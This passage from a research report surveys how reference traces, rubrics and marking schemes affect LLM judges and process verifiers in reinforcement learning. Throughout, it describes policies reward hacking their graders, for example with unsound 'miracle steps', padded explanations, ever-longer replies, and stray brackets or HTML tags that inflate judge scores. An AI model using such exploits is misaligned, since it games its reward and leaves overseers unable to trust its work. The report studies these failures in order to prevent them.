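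With only the format reward and an answer check, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.5%. Adding partial credit for matched steps raised it to 66.1%, and adding the bonuses raised it to 67.2%. With a different starting model, accuracy was only 0.6 points higher with the full reward than with an answer check. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

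The quality of the judge matters even with a reference. When an 8-billion-parameter judge did the counting, accuracy was 63.5%, lower than with the answer check. Accuracy was above 66% with every judge that had at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers also saved rollouts from the start, middle and end of training and had two other models score them with the same reference traces. The training judge's average reward rose from 0.60 to 0.92. GPT-5.5's average rose from 0.60 to 0.87 on the same rollouts, so about 84% of the improvement remained under a different judge. The rest suggests that the policy had adapted slightly to the judge it trained with. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average rose similarly, starting slightly above the training judge's and finishing slightly below it. All three judges used the same traces, so the comparison can't reveal errors in them.

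### Grading a proof against a marking scheme

Olympiad proofs often have no final answer to check, and two good proofs can share few steps. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write such proofs and grades them with a marking scheme for each problem instead of a reference trace. Gemini 3 Pro writes each scheme, which lists checkpoints and their point values, claims that earn no points, and reasons to deduct points. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the problem, the scheme and the finished proof, and returns a score from 0 to 7.

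The format comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). One of its examples asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't real. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have all distinct real roots. The scheme accepts a proof by either of two standard theorems for the last checkpoint. A proof that stops after the second checkpoint gets at most 3 points.

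Qu and colleagues call this an outcome reward because the policy gets one number for the finished proof, but in this report's terms it is a process verifier because the points depend on the steps. Apart from the deductions and caps, the score is weighted recall over the checkpoints, so extra steps don't lower it unless the judge finds an error in them. The judge doesn't score the private reasoning before the proof.

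Before this training, the model had learned to imitate a much larger model's proofs. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on ProofBench, a set of competition proofs, from 33.3% to 44.9%, but hardly changed its score on another set, IMO-ProofBench (39.5% to 40.0%). Its accuracy on olympiad questions with a final answer rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, although training included no answer-only questions.

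Gemini 3 Pro, not the judge used in training, graded the proofs in these tests. An experienced human grader also read a sample and found no clear sign of reward hacking. Their scores agreed on most problems, though Gemini's were sometimes slightly higher. The scores differed greatly on only one problem, where the human found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation. This check is reassuring, but it covers a sample of proofs from the finished system, so it doesn't show whether the training judge's scores drifted away from human grades during training.

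### Solutions that take another route

A reward that compares a solution with a single reference favours the reference's method as well as correctness. With recall as the reward and a $\beta$ of 0.25, the earlier optimal policy multiplies the odds of A relative to D by $e^3$, or about 20. The policy would mostly stop using D's method, even though that method works and the policy might carry it out more reliably.

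One fix is to write criteria that any valid solution can meet. For the primes problem, the criteria might require a solution to establish which numbers below 10 are prime, do the same for 10 to 19, add correctly, and reach 77. D meets all four, because listing the numbers that aren't prime also settles which ones are. A, C and D now score 1, and B scores 0.25. This solves the problem of the alternative route, but C still isn't penalised for padding.

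However, to match D's list against the criteria, the judge now has to check that the list is complete and serves the same purpose. For a difficult proof, this can be nearly as hard as checking the proof without any help. The more freely the criteria accept other methods, the more the score depends on the judge's own mathematical ability, which is what a process reward model relies on. An exact proof checker can accept any valid route without this problem, but only if the policy writes in a formal language.

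Ma and colleagues tested this trade-off with a dataset of 435 model-written proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7. They instructed the judge either to give equivalent credit for valid alternative methods (the flexible prompt) or to penalise departures from the marking scheme (the strict prompt). OpenAI's o3 was off by 0.96 points on average with the flexible prompt and 1.10 with the strict one. For two less accurate judges, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strict prompt worked better, apparently because it stopped them from giving too much credit.

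For training, how a judge ranks proofs of the same problem matters more than the absolute scores it gives them. All three judges' rankings matched the experts' more closely with the flexible prompt. Choosing a prompt by average error alone would have led to the wrong choice for two of the judges.

Qu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion for their smaller judge, which they tested on 438 human-graded proofs. After subtracting each problem's average score, as GRPO does, they found an average error of 1.21 points with the strict prompt and 1.43 with the flexible one, so they trained with the strict prompt.

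The published strict prompt isn't entirely consistent. It tells the judge to give equivalent credit for a different but valid method, but also to automatically penalise a proof that omits any step of the marking scheme. Both instructions apply to a proof like D. It isn't clear how often this conflict lowered the scores of good proofs in training.

Another option is to collect several reference traces and score the solution against the one it matches best. If D's route were among them, D would score 1. This keeps the judge's task simple, but it covers only the routes someone has thought of, and every extra trace adds another chance of a false match.

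The reward can also rely on the answer check when the answer passes and use the trace mainly for partial credit, as in DRT. This reduces the penalty for legitimate solutions that differ from the reference, but it again increases the reward for lucky answers unless the judge detects that the reasoning doesn't support them.

### What the reference changes

The most important change is that the policy's output no longer determines how much work counts as a complete solution. Recall is the fraction of the reference's steps that the solution matches. The lone opening sentence that process reward models scored highly matches none of the four steps, so it scores 0.

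A correct final answer also no longer earns full reward by itself. If the verifier requires the correct list of primes, the earlier rollout that listed 1 as a prime misses one of the four steps and scores 0.75, so the update favours a solution that gets all four right.

As with a 0/1 check, the score has a maximum that some correct solutions reach, so an exploit can tie with A but can't beat it. An exploit can still outrank a correct solution that scores below the maximum. D scores 0.25 under recall, so a rollout that copies three reference steps and invents the rest scores three times as much. Criteria that accept any valid route are fairer to honest solutions, and they also help prevent hacking, because no exploit can outrank D if D can reach the maximum too.

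Comparing a solution with a reference trace should be easier for the verifier than judging it unaided. Recognising that a solution contains the equation 17 + 60 = 77 takes less skill than working out what a complete solution needs.

The policy still learns to increase an imperfect score. Deng and colleagues' text comparison uses a fixed rule that rewards imitation. The other two designs rely on a language model to decide what matches, and Zhao and colleagues' master keys fooled such judges even when the judges were given the correct answer. The value of the reference depends on how much it improves the judge.

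### How accurately do judges grade proofs?

Even strong models make many mistakes when they check proofs without a reference. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts had already labelled each proof as valid or invalid, but the judges saw only the problem and the proof. For the last column of the table, a judge must also explain what is wrong with an invalid proof in a way that agrees with the experts.

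| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

$J$, the acceptance rate for correct work minus the acceptance rate for wrong work (see the section on answer checks), is 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.8. Both are positive, so a policy could still learn from these verdicts if the errors were random. But the errors aren't random. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% had faulty reasoning and another 22% were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps, and a policy could learn to produce these faults.

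GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated equivalent formulations, conventional omissions or unimportant notation choices as errors. So a judge may mark down unusual solutions even without a reference to compare them with.

The study used proofs on which repeated checks by another model had disagreed, so these rates are probably worse than on ordinary proofs. Newer judges may also do better.

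Specialised training can help a lot. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs so that it could judge proofs that deviate from the reference solution. The training reward depended on whether the verifier's explanation, as well as its verdict, agreed with the experts'. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5.

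In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models grade the same solutions with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. They measured agreement with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more heavily. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme, and every model stayed below 0.70, a common standard for automated grading in education, when given both.

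But the average improvement was only 0.06, and some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the extra material. These models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made up claims instead.

This study made its 48 solutions to six olympiad problems by inserting errors into reference solutions, so most of them presumably follow the reference's route. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well judges grade genuine solutions that take a different route.

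Ma and colleagues separated the effect of a reference proof from that of a marking scheme. The table gives the average error in points on the 0-to-7 scale.

| Judge | No help | Reference proof | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
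| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge far more than the reference proof did. Once a judge had the scheme, adding the proof helped only o3. Qu and colleagues saw a similar result with their own judge, whose error rose from 1.19 to 1.26 points when they added a reference proof, so they left it out. A judge apparently benefits most from being told which steps matter and how many points each is worth, and it may not extract this well from a full proof.

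Some of the marking scheme's advantage may come from the experiment's design, because the human experts graded with the same schemes. A judge given the scheme therefore has the standard they applied. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its grades agreed less well with the experts'.

A reference and a marking scheme helped most on bad proofs, where hacking is most likely to begin. Without them, o3 overscored proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. With both, its average bias over all proofs almost disappeared. A policy can exploit a judge that overrates bad proofs, so this error matters more for training than slight harshness on good ones.

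Better grading also helped pick better proofs. The researchers had o3 grade each proof five times with both kinds of help, combined the grades, and picked the highest-graded of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human graders gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points. Always picking the best proof would have given 4.62, and using an o3 judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect gave 2.48. But choosing from 16 samples applies much less optimisation pressure than training does.

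Training could amplify the errors that remained. The combined grader sometimes gave high scores to proofs with false central claims when they mirrored the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods. It also mistook fatal logical errors for small gaps in the explanation.

### Who writes the reference?

For problems that already have known answers, producing traces can be cheap. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write several candidate traces for each problem, then used the same model to check the answer, the logic and any claims about the image. They kept only traces that passed every check, which gave them 14,724 training problems. All their calls to GPT-5.1, including those for an earlier training stage, cost about $670. Because the same model wrote and checked the traces, its checks may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

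Marking schemes can be wrong too. Experts judged only about 85% of the schemes that Ma and colleagues generated to be reasonable and high-quality. Qu and colleagues tried to catch faults earlier, using a small model to remove problems whose published solutions had serious gaps or had drawn objections from other users.

An error in one trace or scheme affects only one problem. If accepted mistakes spread as Li and colleagues describe, it should therefore do less damage than a weakness in the judge that the policy can exploit on every problem. The error can still teach the policy to repeat a false step or avoid a correct one on that problem. If one language model writes all the references, it may also make the same mistake in many of them.

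The method also needs problems that divide into recognisable steps. Deng and colleagues had to exclude solutions that didn't follow a numbered format, and they expect their approach to work less well where experts can't break their reasoning into separate actions. Competition organisers usually publish solutions along with the problems, but Ospanov and colleagues point out that most real tasks, such as reviewing the proof of a new theorem, have no such material.

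## Does checking the process against a reference reduce hacking in experiments?

A reference can make a judge more accurate, but few researchers have tested whether it also reduces hacking during training.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to test this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained one policy with a reward for correct final answers and another with a reward for sound reasoning, then examined how each reached its correct answers.

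### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

The first policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, trained to match reference answers. The researchers collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then looked for solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning and sorted them into six kinds.

| Kind | Example | Solutions |
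|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, which happens not to matter | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares the rule true for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Derives $x = -827$, then writes the correct $x = 73$ on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be right | 18 |
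| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

In one problem, a procedure reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six repetitions the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The policy undid the operations one at a time but counted each as a whole repetition, so it undid only two repetitions instead of six. It still got full reward because two repetitions return any point to its original position, so undoing two gives the same answer as undoing six.

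Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the small policy's correct answers had all relied on unsound reasoning, and gave them to the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro's in 8 of 27 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. o4-mini tends to leave out steps, so some of its reasoning may have been better than it looked.

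### Are miracle steps recalled answers?

Mang and colleagues tested whether a policy that writes the right number after a failed derivation could produce the answer without reasoning. They made the model give only a final answer and listed its 64 most probable responses. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other kinds of unsound solution.

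Blind guessing can't explain this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The researchers think the model probably memorised many answers in pretraining and jumps to them when its derivation fails. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation, and problems with miracle steps may simply have answers that are easier to narrow down.

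### How the rubric reward model works

The second policy's reward came from what the researchers call a rubric reward model, which they built in three stages.

First, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. Its instructions target the six kinds of error, for instance by requiring an explicit link between one step and the next. They also forbid criteria that favour a particular method. In the example included with the instructions, the task is to prove that four points form a square. A proof earns 1 point for naming the properties it will use, 6 for verifying them, and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. It can use side lengths, angles or diagonals.

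Second, Gemini used the rubrics to score solutions from the small model and from Gemini itself on a scale of 0 to 10. People checked 1,320 of these scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low.

Third, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the scores. After some supervised training, it learned by reinforcement with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

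where $s_{\text{pred}}$ is its own score and $s_{\text{target}}$ is Gemini's. Predicting 7 when Gemini gave 4 earns 0.7. The finished model reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score.

This process verifier grades each solution against a rubric, not a reference trace. Gemini wrote each rubric from the problem alone, so the standard is another model's idea of a sound solution rather than a worked solution that someone has checked. The reference answers served only to discard problems that Gemini got wrong, about a tenth of the original 10,000.

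The rubric reward model detected unsound solutions with an $F_1$ of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for an untrained Qwen3-4B given the six kinds of error but no rubric. The rubric may not account for the whole difference, since only the rubric reward model was trained on Gemini's scores.

### What the rubrics changed

Both policies started from the same model and trained for 200 steps with the same settings. The main measure is Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 sampled solutions has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy trained with the answer check scored 26.7%, and the one trained with the rubrics scored 62.6%. The trend was the same on three other benchmarks and with a policy of 8 billion parameters.

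Much of this gain came from reaching the correct answer on more problems. Counting unsound solutions, the first policy reached the correct answer at least once on 57.9% of problems, and the second on 83.9%. But among those problems, the share with at least one sound solution also rose, from 46% to 75%.

The kinds of error changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. On the problem about the moving point, the rubric-trained policy proved that two repetitions cancel out and gave the right answer, then made an arithmetic slip in an unnecessary final check.

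Solutions could also be longer because the policy had learned to use length to get higher scores from the reward model. Mang and colleagues reject this explanation because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). That isn't strong evidence, since harder problems usually need longer solutions. Comparing the reward model's scores for shorter and longer solutions to the same problem would be more useful.

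A more serious weakness is that the error counts leave out unsound solutions that got full marks when Gemini graded them with a rubric, on the grounds that rubrics can't correct errors they miss. But a policy that had hacked the rubric would produce just such solutions, so training could lower the count as much by hiding miracle steps from the rubric as by removing them. The rubric reward model does miss errors, since 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 were unsound.

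### What the human annotators found

Gemini wrote the rubrics, produced the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the final results. It might therefore favour a policy that had learned to write the way Gemini's rubrics require. To test this, annotators labelled solutions with correct answers from both policies without relying on Gemini's verdicts.

They found no such favouritism. Gemini rejected 17% of the rubric-trained policy's sound solutions and 16% of the other policy's. It accepted 1 of the rubric-trained policy's 153 unsound solutions and 8 of the other policy's 152. Gemini was strict, though, and the annotators judged about a quarter of the solutions it rejected to be sound.

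By the same labels, the effect of the rubrics looks much smaller than it does in the headline result. The reasoning was unsound in 152 of the answer-trained policy's 403 correct answers (37.7%) and in 153 of the rubric-trained policy's 457 (33.5%). A difference of four points could easily be chance in samples of this size. The rubric-trained policy produced more correct answers with sound reasoning (304 against 251), but about the same number with unsound reasoning.

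These results are consistent with the rise in Verified Pass@1024, which requires only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, whereas reward hacking concerns what a policy usually writes. The remaining errors may also have been less serious, with fewer miracle steps and more harmless slips, but the paper doesn't report human counts of each type of error for the rubric-trained policy.

The study suggests that rubrics helped the policy find sound solutions to more problems. It is much weaker evidence that rubrics made a typical correct answer more trustworthy. It also compares finished policies, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's scores diverged from true soundness during training.

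### The same reward model with a reference reply

Conversation often has no correct answer, but a good reply can still serve as a reference. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to be an empathetic companion. They tried two rewards, both from WorldPM-72B, a scalar reward model they had fine-tuned on preferences between replies. In one run, the reward was WorldPM's raw score for the policy's reply. In the other, it was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's reply was better than a fixed reference reply.

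The policy hacked both versions by writing longer and longer replies. Their length began to rise sharply after about 3,000 training samples with raw scores and about 4,000 with the reference. The reward also rose more smoothly with the reference. The reference therefore delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. The experiment compared whole replies, so it didn't test whether checking steps reduces hacking.

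Even the delay may not come from any information in the reference. A scalar model scores each reply separately, so its probability that a reply beats the reference presumably follows the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(r_{\text{reply}} - r_{\text{reference}})$. If the reference scores 2 and three of the policy's replies score 3, 5 and 9, their rewards become 0.73, 0.95 and 0.999. The order stays the same, so an overrated long reply still comes first. But its lead over the second reply shrinks from 4 points to 0.05, because no probability can exceed 1.

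If that is how the reward worked, the reference helped mainly by limiting how much a reply could gain from an inflated score. Zhang and colleagues also found that rounding the rewards to 0 or 1 delayed the hacking, which fits this explanation.

A judge that reasons about the conversation before comparing the policy's reply with the reference worked better. Its reward rose steadily, and the replies didn't become far too long. That run also used a second reward for sounding human, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reference. WorldPM had scored higher than this judge on a test set of preferences, with 98.0% accuracy against 93.3%, but the judge's test was stricter because it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders.

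### Adding steps to an outcome reward

While training that judge, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison much closer to the one that matters here. The judge learned by reinforcement too, so for this purpose it was the policy. It read a conversation and two replies, reasoned about them, and chose one. Its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{process}} \cdot r_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. $R_{\text{process}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many key reasoning steps the output contains and whether it follows certain instructions. Because the two parts are multiplied, good steps can't make up for a wrong choice, and a lucky choice with poor reasoning earns little.

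The researchers then set $R_{\text{process}}$ to 1 for every output, so only the outcome affected the reward. The training reward quickly levelled off near its maximum, but accuracy on held-out examples got worse. Outputs relied on stylistic tricks and weak logic. With the full reward, held-out accuracy kept improving.

We would expect this if checking steps reduces hacking. An outcome reward is especially weak for this task because a guess between two replies is right half the time. Still, the researchers describe the result mainly in words and a graph. $R_{\text{process}}$ also covers formatting and other instructions, so the key steps may explain only part of the improvement.

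### The same judge with and without the answer

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether a reference answer helps judges that read and reason about the whole solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for a rule-based checker. The judge marked each solution as correct or incorrect, with or without access to the reference answer.

The reference made the judges much more accurate. It raised the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3-32B by 16 points. The researchers also trained two specialised 32-billion-parameter judges on the policy's own solutions, using labels from a larger model. The one with reference answers reached 92%, about 10 points higher than the one without.

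The policies trained against these judges hardly differed. Before training, the policy averaged 35.2% on five competition benchmarks. Afterwards its averages were as follows.

| Judge used in training | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B with special training | 43.4% | 43.2% |

The reference helped only when the judge was as small as the policy. A much larger judge can probably tell without a reference whether a small model's solution is right. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of the same work, similarly suggests that a judge that reasons can come up with suitable rubric criteria on its own. If a larger judge can do without the reference, references should matter most for training the strongest models, for which no larger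 judge exists, but these experiments didn't test that.

The type of judge made a bigger difference than the reference. The best of three scalar reward models brought the policy to only 36.1%, less than Qwen3-1.7B achieved by judging its own outputs without a reference. The judge's training data also mattered. Specialised judges trained on other models' solutions produced policies that reached 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly worse than the judge with no special training.

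All these figures are benchmark accuracies. A severe collapse would have lowered them, so the policies probably hadn't badly hacked either kind of judge when they were tested. But we can't tell from them whether one judge was closer to failing than the other, or what longer training would have done.

Training settings also affect how much a policy hacks its judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored solutions to grade-school problems from 1 to 5. The judge was given the correct answer and the policy's reasoning, but the policy learned to raise its score with extra brackets and HTML tags while accuracy stalled. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, as did a penalty on large gradients. With the gradient penalty, a weaker judge did as well as a stronger one without it. Two studies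 of references may therefore reach different results because their training settings differ.

### Turning reference answers into criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied both the reference and the rubric in medical question answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers by physician-written criteria.

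When the judge saw only the question and the response, the trained policy scored 23.9%. Adding a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric that a model had written without seeing the reference raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference gave 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from rubrics by human experts. A reference seems to be more useful once someone has turned it into a list of what matters, much as marking schemes helped proof graders more than reference proofs did.

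It's less clear whether the rubrics reduced hacking. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the researchers' HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its biases could have scored well there. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may favour policies trained on them. A judge given a list of criteria still has biases, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus such biases and random noise. Similar training on science questions raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test by up to 7% in relative terms, which is some independent evidence of real improvement.

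Another approach is to remove the judge from training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini read reference answers in advance and pick out key points, along with short keywords for each. During training, a program looks for the keywords in the policy's response. Its content score is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}\left(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\right)}{\max\left(\text{len}(K_z^m),\, \text{len}(K_y^m)\right)}$$

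Here $M$ is the number of key points, and $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the sequences of keywords for point $m$ in the reference and the response. LCS is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. If the reference has "sunlight", "scatter" and "blue", and the response has "scatter", "sunlight" and "blue", the score is 2/3. Repeating keywords lowers the score because it makes the denominator larger. The final reward averages this keyword score with a style score from small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

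Flattery doesn't affect the score from a program that counts keywords, but the program can't check whether an answer makes sense. "Sunlight can't scatter, because the air is blue" gets full marks for content, even though the explanation is wrong. The policy never sees the keyword list, so it has to guess which words will count, and writing a sensible answer is one good way to include them.

Trained with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 37.3 when trained with a scalar reward model and 37.2 with a GPT-4o-mini judge that used rubrics. Jiang and colleagues say their method greatly reduces reward hacking, but these scores measure the policies' performance, not how much they exploited the reward.

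### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What the researchers varied | How they measured hacking | Who or what judged the result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | Answer check or rubric for the reasoning | Unsound reasoning behind correct answers | Human annotators; Gemini-2.5-Pro for the counts by kind | Unsound share 38% → 33%; miracle steps 175 → 50, leaving out solutions with full marks |
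| Zhang and colleagues, companion | Scalar reward model with or without a reference reply | When reply length began to shoot up | Length and reward curves | About 3,000 → 4,000 samples |
| Zhang and colleagues, judge | Outcome reward with or without a score for the reasoning | Training reward compared with held-out accuracy | Preference labels | Accuracy declined without the reasoning score and improved with it |
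| Aggarwal and colleagues | Reasoning judge with or without the reference answer | Not directly; benchmark accuracy | Reference answers | 43.4% → 43.2% with the best judge; 38.8% → 40.7% with the smallest |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Reference answer, rubric, both or neither | Not directly; HealthBench score | GPT-4o-mini, using physicians' criteria | 23.9% with neither; 31.7% with the reference; 32.0% with a rubric; 35.9% with both |
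| Jiang and colleagues | Reference keywords, scalar reward model or rubric judge | Not directly; average of five benchmarks | Language models and fixed rules | 39.8, 37.3 and 37.2 |

Only the first three comparisons measure anything close to hacking, and only two of those involve checking the reasoning. Those two compare an outcome reward with one that also depends on the steps, but neither tests the effect of removing the reference from a judge of the steps. Rahman and colleagues compared scoring whole solutions with scoring steps, but none of their learned scorers had a reference. Xu and colleagues added reference traces to an answer check, but reported accuracy for the different rewards rather than hacking.

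The missing experiment would train two policies against the same step-scoring judge, giving the judge a trusted reference trace for only one of them. Training would continue long enough for hacking to appear, with an independent measure of sound reasoning throughout. Ideally, the experiment would also train two more policies with the same judge scoring only the final answer.

Mang and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, saying that they can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from the strength of Gemini, the teacher for their reward model. The obvious control is to have Gemini score solutions without rubrics, which they considered too expensive. They estimate that scoring every step would take about 200 Gemini calls per problem (ten solutions of twenty steps each), whereas writing a rubric takes one.

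A cheaper control seems possible. Gemini scored whole solutions with the rubrics to create the reward model's training data. It could score the same solutions again without the rubrics, and the researchers could train a second reward model on the new scores. Rescoring would cost roughly as much as the original scoring, and Gemini would be the teacher for both reward models.

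## How are process verifiers hacked, and can this be predicted before training?

For proofs or medical advice, researchers usually need another fallible judge to tell whether a policy has hacked a process verifier. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task so simple that a program can determine exactly which reasons are correct. They trained policies against checkers with known flaws and tracked the exact score throughout.

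### Reasons that a program can check

The task is to explain the decisions of an access gate, a program that allows or blocks requests such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. A request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, how the user logged in and whether the message contains credentials. The gate checks an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that fits. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the decision for every possible request. The policy (the language model, not the access rules) reads the request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

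Suppose a gate blocks interns from sending credentials and allows everything else. When an intern tries to email a password, the sender's role and the presence of credentials together guarantee that the gate blocks the request, whatever the other eight features are. Neither is enough alone. They form a *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that guarantees the decision but no longer does so if you remove any one of them. Some decisions have several such reasons. If a manager sends an email without credentials, the role is enough for the gate to allow it, and so is the absence of credentials.

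A text-matching program lists the features that an explanation mentions. Write $E$ for this list and $U$ for all the features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason $m$. The exact reward is the $F_1$ score

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision, $P$, is the share of the mentioned features that matter. Recall, $R$, is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation covers.

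This counts as a process verifier with an exact oracle because it scores the reasons as well as the decision. But it can't check whether an explanation connects the features sensibly, so one that names the right two features and then makes an absurd claim about them still gets full marks.

### Checkers with known flaws

The researchers replaced the exact reward with seven kinds of flawed checker:

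- The answer check tests only whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The sufficiency check measures how far the mentioned features settle the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones.
- The recall check uses $R$ and ignores $P$.
- The noisy checker wrongly flips each feature between "mentioned" and "not mentioned" with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- The coarse checker can't distinguish between related features, such as the three that describe a message's contents.
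- The outdated checker is missing one of the gate's rules.
- The judge is Claude Haiku, which replaces the text-matching program and decides which features an explanation mentions.

For the intern's request, three possible explanations would score as follows.

| Features mentioned | Precision | Recall | True reward | Sufficiency check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and credentials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
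| Role only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The padded explanation mentions every feature, so it certainly determines the decision and gets full marks on the sufficiency check. It would also get full marks on the recall check, as the padded solution to the primes problem did.

### Measuring selection error

Before training, the researchers measured each checker's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations whose true rewards differ. A tie counts as half an error. For each of 60 requests, they used templates to write six kinds of explanation: one that is faithful, one that gives half of the reason, one that mentions every feature, one that states only the decision, one that states the wrong decision, and one that mentions only irrelevant features. They also recorded whether each checker over-rates or under-rates explanations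 on average, and called those that over-rate them *optimistic*.

In the table above, the sufficiency check correctly ranks the first explanation above the second, ties the first with the third, and wrongly ranks the third above the second. Its selection error is therefore 0.5. The answer check ties all three pairs, so its selection error is also 0.5.

But these two checkers would affect training very differently. If the three explanations formed a GRPO group, the answer check would give each an advantage of zero. The sufficiency check would give +0.71 to both the faithful and the padded explanation, and −1.41 to the one that mentions only the role. So to predict how a checker will affect training, we also need to know how often its rewards differ within a group, which a short trial run can measure.

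### What the policies learned

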